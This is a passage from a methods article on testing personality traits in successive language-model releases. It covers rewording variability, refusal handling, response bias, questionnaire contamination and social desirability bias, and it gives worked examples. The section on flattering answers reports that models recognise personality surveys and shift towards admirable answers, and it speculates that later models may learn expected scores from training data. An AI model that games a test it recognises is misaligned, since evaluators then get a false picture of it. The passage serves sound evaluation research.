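The team also used a Qwen model to help write 100 rewordings of each item, which two of the researchers checked and improved. Rewording increased variability more than reordering did in the four largest models in this comparison, but the difference was not significant in the 19 smaller ones. *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang et al., 2025) likewise reports that models' scores vary more than people's on retesting and shift when items are reworded.

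Rewordings need to be checked because a change in meaning will be mistaken for instability. In the inventory that Tosato and colleagues adapted for language models, "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects", which is arguably close, but "Is generally trusting" became "Tends to accept premises without question", which turns a virtue into a fault. The adapted items produced about as much variability as the originals, so questions about human life are not the only reason for unstable answers, though the researchers treat the adapted version as a preliminary check that needs validation.

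### Extracting answers and keeping refusals

A model may reply "4", "1: 4", a sentence containing a number, or an explanation that it has no feelings to report. The tester needs to write a rule for turning these replies into scores before seeing the results, and apply the same rule to every version. If the rule accepts only bare digits and a new version tends to add a sentence, the rule will discard that version's valid answers.

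The instructions strongly affect how many answers go missing. Tosato and colleagues told models to reply with a single digit and to make their best guess if unsure. They discarded any run containing an invalid answer, which removed at most 0.35% of runs in any experiment with the original questionnaires. Shao and colleagues kept unanswered items as data, and 13.32% of items ended without a valid answer. Discarding whole runs would not have worked there, because if each item of a 44-item inventory had a 13% chance of being blank, independently of the others, only about two runs in a thousand would be complete.

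Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left 1.94% of items without a valid answer, while DeepSeek-V3.2 left 37.81%. The rate also differed within families, at 10.90% for GPT-5.4 and 4.65% for GPT-5.4 mini. Every model left more items without a valid answer in English than in Chinese. For Kimi-K2, the rate was 34.06% in English and 6.45% in Chinese. Invalid or missing answers were most common on items about a person's emotional and social life. The rate was 27.44% for items on emotional stability, but below 3.4% for those on dominance, moral disengagement and sadistic impulse.

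Dropping items that lack a valid answer, without comment, can change a score even when the recorded answers stay the same. On an invented ten-item scale, for example, the old version of a model scores 4 on six items and 2 on the other four, for an average of 3.2. The new version gives the same six answers and declines the other four, so its average rises to 4.0. Shao and colleagues averaged whatever valid items remained in a dimension, even if only one did, so their scores could have this problem. A safer report gives the missing rate beside each score and recalculates both versions' scores on the items that both answered.

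Shao and colleagues resubmitted an item up to four times after an empty, refused or unreadable reply and counted it as missing only if all five attempts failed. Under that rule, a model that declines an item 60% of the time, independently on each attempt, would have it counted as missing only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Their published rates of missing answers are therefore lower than the share of first replies that failed, so testers should record the first reply as well as the final one.

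Refusals also help identify a model. Shao and colleagues trained classifiers, programs that learn to sort examples into categories, on four of the five runs and had them name the model behind each profile in the fifth. Random guessing among the nine models would be right 11% of the time. The classifiers were right 67% to 78% of the time using only the pattern of missing answers, 81% to 83% using only the scored answers, and about 84% using both.

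### Why both studies can be right

A simple way to write a trait score is

s(v, p, r) = m(v) + w(v, p) + e(v, p, r)

Here m(v) is the average score of version v over all reasonable ways of giving the test, w(v, p) is the shift caused by a particular way p, and e(v, p, r) is the chance variation of run r. Shao and colleagues kept p fixed within each language across repeated runs and found that e was small compared with the differences between models. Tosato and colleagues removed most of e by using temperature 0 in their main experiments, varied p, and found that w was substantial. Psychologists call consistency across repeated runs test-retest reliability and consistency across ways of giving the test parallel-forms reliability, and a model can have high test-retest reliability but low parallel-forms reliability.

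The classifiers' success therefore shows that m + w differs between models, which could happen even if every model had the same m. Shao and colleagues' comparisons also suggest that scores depend partly on the language and instructions used. Classifiers trained on one language and tested on the other did worse, reaching at best 78% from English to Chinese and 73% from Chinese to English. Changing the instructions preserved much of each model's profile but shifted some scores, most on the MFQ-30 and least for the two GPT-5.4 models.

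An invented comparison shows what this means for a headline. An older version scores 4.20 on agreeableness and a newer one 4.00. Each score is the average of five runs under one wording, and single runs have a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error of the difference (its expected error from chance alone) is √(0.05²/5 + 0.05²/5), or about 0.03. The fall is more than six times as large, and the tester announces that the new model is less agreeable. The tester then tries four more wordings:

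| Wording | Older version | Newer version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.20 | 4.00 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 4.10 | +0.35 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 4.40 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 3.90 | 3.60 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 4.40 | 4.35 | −0.05 |
| Average | 4.15 | 4.09 | −0.06 |

Each version's scores now have a standard deviation of about 0.3 across wordings, so the fall of 0.2 looks small. The five changes average −0.06, with a standard error of 0.11, so there is no detectable change.

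The 0.3 spread across wordings does not by itself rule out a real fall of 0.2. If the newer version had scored 0.2 lower under all five wordings, the fall would be convincing, because each wording would have shifted both versions' scores equally and the shift would cancel. Whether a fall is convincing depends on how much the change varies between wordings, so both versions must receive the same set.

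More runs under wording 1 would have made the false finding look more certain, because they would have shrunk the standard error further without exposing the mistake. Lin warns against this error of treating many outputs from one model as if they came from independent participants. In the example, the changes have a standard deviation of 0.25 across wordings, so seven wordings would bring the standard error just below 0.1 and 25 would bring it to 0.05.

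### What to archive before a model disappears

Lin observes that evidence of reliability for one version does not carry over to the next, so the tester has to repeat the variations on every release. Once a developer withdraws a model, nobody can repeat them on it or try new wordings. Fujimoto and Takemoto ran into this problem when they wanted to check an earlier ChatGPT result.

A usable archive contains:

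- the version identifier, the test dates, the system prompt, and the temperature and reasoning settings
- every prompt word for word, including the order of items and options in each run
- every raw reply, including failed attempts, with the probabilities of the answer options where the API supplies them
- the code that turned replies into scores

Raw replies are more useful than scores because later researchers can apply new extraction rules to them. For an open model, the archive should also include the weights and the software that ran them, so that researchers can run new tests. A closed model needs extra testing before it is retired, with more wordings than the current comparison needs and in every language that a future comparison might use. This testing should also collect some longer answers to open questions, which later researchers could score with new methods.

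## Separating answer style from the trait

Repeating a questionnaire or rewording its instructions will not reveal that a model always leans towards the same end of the scale, because the lean repeats as reliably as a trait would. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration by comparing the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to a 50-item Big Five inventory with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. The models often agreed with opposite statements, such as being introverted and being extraverted. The researchers measured this by flipping the reverse-keyed answers and subtracting their average from the average of the forward-keyed ones. The difference is close to zero on average in people, but on the five-point scale it was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's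 figure was higher than those of 89% of the people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant.

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) developed a method that divides each score into a trait and a response bias, and applied it to 56 models. This matters when comparing generations, because a new version with less response bias than the old one will get different scores even if its trait is the same.

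### The parts of one answer

Leaving out the subscripts for respondent and item, Meyer and colleagues write an answer as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale (3 on a 1–5 scale), θ is the respondent's trait level, b is the response bias (negative for a respondent who leans towards the low end) and ε is noise. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. Ignoring noise, a respondent with θ = 4 and b = 0.5 answers a forward-keyed item with 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 and a reverse-keyed one with 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. Without the bias, the answers would be 4 and 2. The trait moves the two answers in opposite directions, while the bias moves both in the same direction.

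Over many items the noise averages out. If F is the average raw answer to the forward-keyed items and R the average raw answer to the reverse-keyed ones, then

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting R from F removes b, and adding them removes θ, which gives the two estimators:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

b = (F + R)/2 − m

R must be computed from raw answers. Scoring programs often flip the reverse-keyed answers when loading the data, which makes their average θ − b. Half the difference between the two averages then gives the bias b, not the trait θ. Sühr and colleagues' index is the full difference, so it equals 2b for any single trait. Their pooled figures therefore imply a bias of about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 0.3 for GPT-4.

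Experienced researchers get the direction of items wrong too. In *Probable but Not Valid*, a study of how well models imitate survey respondents, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had to revise the scoring of their own earlier audit. The new code flips the models' answers to 13 reverse-keyed items before comparing them with human answers that the researchers had already flipped. This changed the ranking of the models. They recommend checking one item whose answer is known in advance, which is enough to catch the mistake.

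### What the correlation between the two averages reveals

Across many respondents, the correlation between F and R shows whether trait or bias varies more. Suppose the respondents differ only in the trait. Those with a high θ have a high F and a low R, so the correlation is negative. If they differ only in the bias, those with a high b have a high F and a high R, and the correlation is positive. When both vary, independently of each other, the covariance is

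Cov(F, R) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

where σ_b² is the variance of the bias across respondents and σ_θ² that of the trait. Ignoring noise, F and R each have variance σ_θ² + σ_b². Dividing the covariance by this variance gives the correlation ρ, and rearranging gives the share of variance that comes from the bias:

σ_b² / (σ_θ² + σ_b²) = (1 + ρ)/2

A correlation of −0.82 means that bias accounts for 9% of the differences between respondents, and a correlation of +0.68 means that it accounts for 84%.

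Meyer and colleagues used this test on the 300-item IPIP-NEO, which has at least 24 items keyed in each direction for every trait. The respondents were 20,993 people from an existing dataset and 56 instruction-tuned models: 46 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and ten proprietary ones from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. Each model counted as one respondent and answered each item in a new conversation, using greedy decoding and no persona.

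| Correlation between F and R | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,993 people | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |
| 56 models | +0.73 | +0.64 | +0.81 | +0.61 | +0.68 |
| 51 models that varied their answers | +0.63 | +0.57 | +0.74 | +0.55 | +0.59 |

Bias therefore accounts for 9–16% of the variance between people and 81–90% of the variance between models. Five of the models, including Llama 3.2 1B, gave the same number for all 300 items. Without those five models, the correlations are smaller but still clearly positive, and the formula gives a bias share of about 78–87%.

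These percentages describe differences between models, not how much of any one model's score is bias. If every model were equally agreeable, all the differences between their agreeableness scores would come from bias, however small the bias was. The models' estimated trait levels were in fact close together, near the midpoint of the scale, on all five traits. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, also found little variation between models when they gave a Big Five inventory to 244 of them from 49 families. Differences between models made up only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits were also almost indistinguishable in the answers, with correlations of at least 0.92. Ranking models by personality would mean relying on small differences, most of which reflect answer style, judging by the 56 models.

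### How the bias changes with capability

Among the 46 open models, larger ones had only slightly smaller biases. The correlation between absolute bias and log parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, depending on the trait, and was never statistically significant.

The proprietary models, the most capable in the sample, had smaller biases than the open ones, significantly so on agreeableness and neuroticism. The proprietary models' bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues consider even this comparison too lenient on the models, because the estimate of one person's bias is quite noisy. All the models were more biased than the average person, but that standard is arguably too strict, because averaging thousands of people also cancels real biases in opposite directions.

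### How bias can look like reliability

A response bias can make a scale's items correlate, and so raise Cronbach's alpha, without any trait. Once reverse-keyed items are flipped, two items with the same keying have a covariance of σ_θ² + σ_b², because the trait and the bias shift both scores in the same direction. For two items with opposite keying, the covariance is σ_θ² − σ_b². If all items are forward-keyed, the bias raises every correlation. On a long scale with equal numbers of both keyings, the bias terms almost cancel, leaving only the trait variance.

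Meyer and colleagues introduced the term response orthogonality for the share of items on which the trait and the response bias favor opposite answers. They checked its effect on 29 instruments, counting each trait or facet scale separately. These were the Big Five scales and 24 measures of risk preference that 1,507 people had already completed. Some of the 24 are questionnaires and others are tasks, such as choosing between two lotteries. In a lottery task, labeling the risky option "A" in some problems and "B" in others is the equivalent of reverse keying. A model that always answers "B" will look adventurous if the risky option is always "B", and inconsistent if the labels alternate.

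Across the 29 instruments, orthogonality and the average inter-item correlation had a correlation of −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers had an average inter-item correlation of 0.61 and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average inter-item correlation fell to about zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52 on one task. People's answers were less consistent than the models' on the mostly forward-keyed scales and more consistent on the balanced ones.

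The pattern for models held in all ten combinations of settings the researchers tried, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.95. They varied whether earlier items stayed in the conversation, whether they recorded the chosen answer or the probabilities of all the answers, and whether the scale ran in the usual direction. Difficulty with negation does not explain the pattern either, since leaving out the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation hardly changed the Big Five results.

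High alpha on a balanced inventory is therefore much better evidence of a trait than high alpha on an all-forward one. Serapio-García and colleagues obtained reliabilities above 0.90 on the IPIP-NEO by giving one model many short biographies. An additive bias cannot produce such values on a nearly balanced inventory, so the biographies must have changed the part of the answers that reflects the trait. This holds even if the default personas of different models differ mainly in answer style.

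### Two versions compared

Suppose a tester gives two versions of a model the same extraversion scale, with answers from 1 to 5. Version A has a forward mean of 4.2 and a reverse mean of 3.4. Version B has means of 3.8 and 2.6. Then:

Version A: θ = 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4 and b = (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8

Version B: θ = 3 + (3.8 − 2.6)/2 = 3.6 and b = (3.8 + 2.6)/2 − 3 = 0.2

| Scale the tester uses | Version A | Version B | Change |
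|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed items only | 4.2 | 3.8 | −0.4 |
| Reverse-keyed items only, flipped | 2.6 | 3.4 | +0.8 |
| Equal numbers of both | 3.4 | 3.6 | +0.2 |

A tester using only forward-keyed items would report that the new version is less extraverted, while one using only reverse-keyed items would report a large rise in extraversion. The balanced estimate is a small rise, and the versions differ mostly in how readily they agree with items regardless of content.

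Meyer and colleagues show how far someone can alter a real model's profile by choosing the items. They scored each model on the forward-keyed items alone and on the reverse-keyed items alone, using the 14 instruments that have enough of both. The difference between the two scores equals 2|b|. On their index of average bias, the average person scored 0.09, the proprietary models averaged 0.23 and the open models averaged 0.48. Biases were larger on the risk instruments than on the personality scales, and the researchers suspect this is because training data contain more text about personality tests and how people answer them.

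In general, if a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the usual score is

score = θ + (1 − 2p)b

and the change between two versions is the change in θ plus (1 − 2p) times the change in b. In the example this is 0.2 − 0.6(1 − 2p). The new version appears less extraverted on any scale where fewer than a third of the items are reverse-keyed, and more extraverted on any scale where more than a third are.

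If newer versions tend to have smaller biases, scores on unbalanced scales will drift from one generation to the next even when no trait changes. For example, the fall in bias from 0.75 in GPT-3.5 to 0.3 in GPT-4 would lower the average answer to forward-keyed items by 0.45 points. Scores would drift upwards in a family whose early models leaned towards the low end. The GPT figures cover only one pair of generations from one developer. Meyer and colleagues compared models of different sizes and types rather than successive releases, so whether bias shrinks steadily within a family remains to be tested.

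### Instruments with few reverse-keyed items

Several of the most popular questionnaires are badly balanced, and the balance differs between scales of the same questionnaire. The table below uses the published scoring keys of the BFI-44 and the SD3 to show how each score would change if a model's bias fell from 0.8 to 0.2, as in the example, while its traits stayed the same.

| Scale | Reverse-keyed items | Part of the bias left in the score (1 − 2p) | Apparent change |
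|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 agreeableness, conscientiousness | 4 of 9 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| BFI-44 extraversion, neuroticism | 3 of 8 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| BFI-44 openness | 2 of 10 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| SD3 narcissism | 3 of 9 | 0.33 | −0.20 |
| SD3 psychopathy | 2 of 9 | 0.56 | −0.33 |
| SD3 Machiavellianism | 0 of 9 | 1.00 | −0.60 |

Only the model's tendency to choose high numbers has changed, but a tester could easily read the new scores as a change of character. The new version seems much less manipulative, somewhat less open to new ideas and about as agreeable as before, as if its developer had wanted a more honest and conventional product.

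Besides the IPIP-NEO, balanced alternatives include the HEXACO-100, an inventory of six traits. According to the scoring key in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026), 50 of its 100 items are reverse-keyed. Balance within each trait matters more than the total, so a tester should count the items scale by scale. Balanced keying does not remove social desirability bias, because flattering answers move responses to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, just as a trait does.

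### Where the method may fail

The equation assumes that the bias adds the same amount to every answer, which cannot be true near the ends of the answer scale. For a model with θ = 4.8 and b = 0.5, the equation predicts an average of 5.3 on the forward-keyed items, but the highest possible answer is 5. The reverse-keyed average is 1.7. From 5 and 1.7, the estimators give θ = 4.65 and b = 0.35, both too low. Tosato and colleagues found that larger models give more extreme answers on most traits, so this error could grow from one generation to the next. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their equation also leaves out preferences for the ends or the middle of the scale.

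A model's bias b was stable within one inventory but less stable across questionnaires and tasks. A tester therefore cannot estimate the bias on the IPIP-NEO and subtract it from a score on the SD3.

The direction of the bias is also unclear. Some of the 56 models leaned towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end, which is evidence against a general habit of agreeing acquired in training. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models yes/no questions about legal texts and concluded that, in English, they lean towards "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement. The counts allow another reading. When asked whether it disagreed with a classification, GPT-4o answered "no" 1,476 times, which Braun compares with the 1,265 times it chose the second of two options in a neutral question. But "no" here means the same as the first option,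 which GPT-4o had chosen 2,129 times. On this comparison, all five models moved away from the first option under every wording of this kind, perhaps because they favour whichever option a neutral question lists first. Under either reading, a bias measured with one answer format may not carry over to another.

The sample includes only ten proprietary models, which Meyer and colleagues say is too few to estimate the bias share separately. The correlations between F and R were positive but weaker for these models than for the open ones. This suggests that bias makes up more than half of the differences between proprietary models, but less than the 81–90% for the whole sample. All three OpenAI models come from the GPT-5.4 generation, so the data include no earlier GPT model for comparison. A claim that a new ChatGPT differs from the previous one would need a separate balanced test of both versions.

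Finally, models can still have individual differences even when bias makes up a large share of their questionnaire scores. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how arousing or how concrete a word is. They divided each rating into the models' shared view of the word, the model's overall offset (the counterpart of b), noise, and a part specific to that model and that word. This last part accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for pleasantness to 34.0% for association with gender. Some of it may still be answer style, because a model that uses the ends of the scale more than others do would also add to this part. The study did not test whether these differences predict how the models behave elsewhere.

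### Using an all-forward instrument

Some comparisons need an instrument without reverse-keyed items, perhaps because earlier model versions took it and are no longer available. Reversing the whole answer scale does not separate trait from bias, since the pattern across the 29 instruments was the same with reversed scales. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the scale for only half the items, which would separate the two without new wording, but nobody has tested this on models. Writing reversed versions of the items is more established, although in people reversed items seem to reduce validity slightly, and a reversed item may not be the exact opposite of the original.

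Centring helps with the PVQ-40, which has no reverse-keyed items. An additive bias raises all 40 answers by the same amount, so subtracting their mean removes it. The MFQ-30 has no reverse-keyed items either. Differences between its foundations are free of the bias if the model has the same bias in both halves of the questionnaire, but one half asks about relevance and the other about agreement. A tester should therefore first compare the model's average answer in each half.

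## Checking for memorized items and flattering answers

Balanced keying corrects for a model's tendency to favor one end of the answer scale, but not for contamination (the test's items or scoring rules are in the training data) or social desirability bias (the model picks answers that make it look good). Both can differ between releases, and a tester can mistake a difference in either for a change of character.

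### What models remember of the questionnaires

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models from six families on the English versions of the BFI-44, PVQ-40, MFQ and SD3. They gave the models five tasks, ran each three times and averaged the results over the four questionnaires.

| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Baseline |
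|---|---|---|---|
| Write out an item, given only the questionnaire's name and the item's number (similarity in meaning to the original; 1 is identical) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32, from a plain definition of the trait |
| Fill in an item's masked key word (share correct) | 0.39 | 0.79 | Unknown |
| Name the trait an item measures (F1 score; 1 is perfect) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for guessing on the BFI-44 |
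| State how many points each answer earns (average error in points) | 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
| Choose the answer that earns a requested score (average error in points) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

The paper also reports Fleiss' kappa values between 0.75 and 0.92. These measure how much four people agreed on which word to mask in each item, and are not memorization rates.

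The most direct test of memory asked models to write out the items. The average model came no closer to the original than a definition of the trait would, but GPT-5 was a clear exception. When a language model graded the reconstructions from 1 (highly dissimilar) to 6 (highly similar), GPT-5 averaged 5.74 on the BFI-44, while most other models scored about 2 or lower. GPT-5 averaged only 2.77 on the PVQ-40 and 2.12 on the MFQ. Some striking figures in the detailed results come from very few replies. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 on a different similarity measure for the MFQ, but that score covers only the 3% of requests it didn't refuse.

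The high scores on the other tasks are weaker evidence of contamination, because anyone who knows what extraversion means can assign a new item about parties to it. The researchers also had no newly written items for comparison. A model can evidently produce a profile on request without remembering the questionnaire. Qwen3 14B reconstructed items worse than the baseline and filled in only 29% of the key words, yet it missed the requested scores by just 0.15 points on average.

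Han and colleagues conclude that contamination is strongest for the BFI-44 and PVQ-40, which researchers cite more often than the other two questionnaires. Their baselines make this less clear. Reconstructed PVQ-40 items scored 0.37, below the 0.41 for a plain definition of the value, whereas SD3 items scored 0.24, above their baseline of 0.19. Memorization also did not increase in every model family. The share of key words filled in rose from 40% for GPT-4o to 46% for GPT-4.1 and 79% for GPT-5, but it hardly changed between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (65%) and Sonnet 4.5 (64%) and fell slightly between Gemini 2.0 Flash (45%) and 2.5 Flash (41%).

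### Answers that shift towards the admirable pole

Social desirability bias is an old problem in human surveys. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), the psychologist Allen Edwards described in 1953 how the desirability of a trait predicts whether people will claim it. Psychologists later wrote scales to detect this bias, using statements that few people can truthfully endorse, such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake".

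Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, looked for it in models by varying how many items of a 100-item Big Five inventory they put into one prompt. Each batch went into a new conversation, so the model saw only the items in that batch. They ran each condition 30 times. As the batch grew from one item to 20, GPT-4's scores moved as follows:

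| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The last column shows each change divided by the standard deviation of scores among people. The average shift is 1.20 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile.

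The comparison between models used batches of one and ten, and newer and larger models in this sample shifted more. The shift was 0.37 standard deviations for text-davinci-002 (an early GPT model), 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and 1.06 for GPT-4. It was 0.18 for Llama 2 and 0.98 for Llama 3. Both Llama models have 70 billion parameters, so size does not explain the difference between them. Claude 3 Opus shifted by 0.62 and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku by 0.29.

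Comparisons between generations can mislead even when the prompts are identical, because batching questions affects some models more than others. In batches of ten, Llama 3's answers shift 0.8 standard deviations further towards the admirable end of the scale than Llama 2's do. A tester using these batches would therefore get more admirable scores for Llama 3 than a tester asking one question at a time, and neither test alone would show that the two models differ in their sensitivity to batching.

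The researchers attribute the shift to models recognising that they are taking a personality test. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-3.5. Telling GPT-4 that a single item came from a Big Five survey shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items, so the effect does not require a longer prompt. Paraphrased items produced a similar shift, so the models do not need to remember the exact wording.

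O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, later found a similar shift toward flattering answers, but did not find that larger models shifted more. The study gave four OpenAI models questionnaires on anxiety, depression, alcohol and lifestyle, with the items presented either one at a time or all together. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers looked healthier when the items appeared together. GPT-4o mini, a small model, shifted most on anxiety and depression, and the larger o1 shifted least. On the alcohol questionnaire, GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when the items appeared together.

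O'Malley also explains that single-item answers may not be the model's honest answers, because a model without context may choose something near the middle of the scale. GPT-4o mini scored 17.5 out of 27 for depression when given the items one at a time and 5.6 when given them together, while the average person scores about 3. GPT-4's single-item scores in the table above are also near the midpoint of 3, so part of its shift could be a move away from noncommittal answers. Midpoint answers do not explain everything, since the o1 models' single-item answers on alcohol were well above the middle of the scale and GPT-4o's were near the bottom.

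### Why balanced keying does not remove the bias

The estimators in the previous section cannot separate flattery from a trait, because a flattering respondent agrees more with "I sympathise with others' feelings" and less with "I insult people", just as a more agreeable one does. Let d be the push that desirability gives to the trait score, positive for agreeableness and negative for neuroticism. Ignoring noise, the answer to an item becomes

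x = m + k(θ + d − m) + b

with the other symbols as before. The forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages become

F = θ + d + b

R = 2m − θ − d + b

and the trait estimate is m + (F − R)/2 = θ + d. On a five-point scale, a model with θ = 3.2 and d = 0.8 has averages of 4 and 2, and so does one with θ = 4 and no desire to please. No amount of balancing can tell them apart. The same push makes items for a trait rise and fall together when its strength varies between respondents, so Lin warns that it can inflate Cronbach's alpha.

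Salecha and colleagues found that reverse keying reduced the shift toward socially desirable answers. GPT-4 moved by 0.76 points on a version with only forward-keyed items and by 0.37 points on a version with only reverse-keyed ones. If the difference comes from an additive bias that acts in opposite directions on the two versions, averaging them cancels the bias and leaves a shift of about 0.57 points. Keying would then remove the bias but not the shift caused by desirability. The reverse-keyed version relied on negations, though, which may have weakened the effect in some other way.

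### How repeated testing could make it worse

Every published comparison of models adds text to the web, from which developers collect training data. A later model may train on the items, the answer key and papers reporting earlier models' scores. It could then learn that a chatbot scores about 4.3 on agreeableness and answer to match. Models would appear to have a stable character across generations because the later ones had learned the earlier ones' scores.

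There is evidence that GPT-5 can recite most of the BFI-44, that many models can produce a requested score, and that models shift their answers when they can recognise a test. The rest of this account is conjecture. Han and colleagues did not test whether contamination changes models' scores under ordinary instructions, and Salecha and colleagues did not trace the shift to any training text.

A stable score can therefore have more than one explanation. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, the average agreeableness score on a Big Five inventory was 4.24 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 4.27 for both GPT-4o and GPT-5, compared with 3.66 for people. We can't tell from these scores whether OpenAI trained the same kindly manner into all three models, whether the models learned what a chatbot is supposed to score, or whether they are all giving flattering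 answers.

### What the remedies achieve

**Newly written parallel items.** A parallel form is a second version of a test that measures the same thing with different items. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, had GPT-5 rephrase three questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and two researchers corrected the new items. They gave both forms to 17 models and to 150 people, because people also change some answers when the wording changes. The models were acceptably consistent across the two forms, but less so when the researchers reversed the order of the answer options. This is mild evidence that the answers do not depend on memory of exact wording. Rephrasing does not reduce flattering answers, as Salecha and colleagues' paraphrases showed, and Tosato and colleagues found that models answered items adapted for them no more consistently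 than the originals.

**Asking one item per conversation** removes the clues that other items provide, and a tester can do it with any existing questionnaire. But a single item may still reveal the trait being measured, since the models in Han and colleagues' study nearly always matched an item to its trait when given the list of traits. Answers near the midpoint may also be weak evidence of how the model answers with more context.

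**Forced choice between equally desirable statements.** Here the model sees two statements about different traits, such as one on openness and one on conscientiousness, and says which describes it better. Suppose each statement's appeal is the sum of a part that reflects the trait, aθ, and a part that reflects its desirability, d. The choice then depends on

(a₂θ₂ + d₂) − (a₁θ₁ + d₁)

and if d₁ = d₂, desirability drops out.

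Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built 30 pairs of statements matched for desirability. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated each statement's desirability from 1 to 9, and the ratings within a pair differed by at most 0.18. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then answered as 50 invented characters with known Big Five profiles, first honestly and then to make the best possible impression. All 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly towards the admirable pole on ordinary rating scales, but only four did with forced choice. Larger models did not consistently shift less than smaller ones.

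Forced choice has drawbacks. Simply counting the choices gives every respondent the same total across the five traits, 30 points here, so a new version could not score higher on all five even if it had changed on all of them. Okada and colleagues avoided this with a statistical model that estimates each trait from the pattern of choices, but fitting it takes many respondents, which is why they needed the 50 characters. Forced choice also recovered the characters' intended profiles less accurately than ratings did, although most correlations stayed above 0.5 and the format collected only half as many answers. The experiment measured how much models playing assigned characters can fake when told to, so how much forced choice changes a model's default profile is still unknown.

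**Scenarios.** Psychologists often hide the purpose of a question by putting it in a story. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having eleven models and about 500 people per task rate short descriptions of people that varied in gender, religion, nationality and other details. The method reduces flattering answers in people, but not in models. Some models rated Syrians more favourably than Poles or Ukrainians, the reverse of the human pattern, while less explicit tests still found bias against marginalised groups. The effect was strongest in instruction-tuned models. The researchers suspect that naming a group is itself what prompts flattering answers, so a scenario that names what it measures may be no better than a questionnaire.

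Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, rewrote questionnaire items to make their purpose less obvious, and eight open models answered items for the same trait less consistently. The original profiles were therefore probably coherent partly because the models recognised the trait being tested. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPT*, replaced the questionnaire with new inkblots, ambiguous pictures and unfinished sentences, because models recognised the classic ones. Instructions that encouraged flattering answers shifted questionnaire scores, especially for suicidal thoughts, but barely moved responses to the new material. Without such instructions, questionnaires were slightly better at recovering an assigned personality. A second language model has to interpret the free-form replies, so scores for two releases are comparable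 only if the same model interprets both.

### A check for each new release

The simplest check compares published items with fresh ones. The tester writes new items for the same traits, with the same balance of keying and similar desirability, and keeps them off the web. People should answer both sets, because new items may just be easier or harder to agree with. Both model versions then answer both sets, one item per conversation. Here is an invented result for agreeableness:

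| | Published items | Fresh items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.7 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Older version | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| Newer version | 4.5 | 3.9 | 0.6 |

The newer version scores 0.4 points higher on agreeableness than the older one on the published items but the same on the fresh items, so the gap between the two sets has grown from 0.2 to 0.6. The rise probably comes from familiarity with the test, provided that it exceeds the spread between wordings and that the fresh items can detect a change. The tester can check the fresh items by prompting the newer version to be very agreeable and then very disagreeable. If the fresh scores move about as much as the published ones, the items are sensitive enough.

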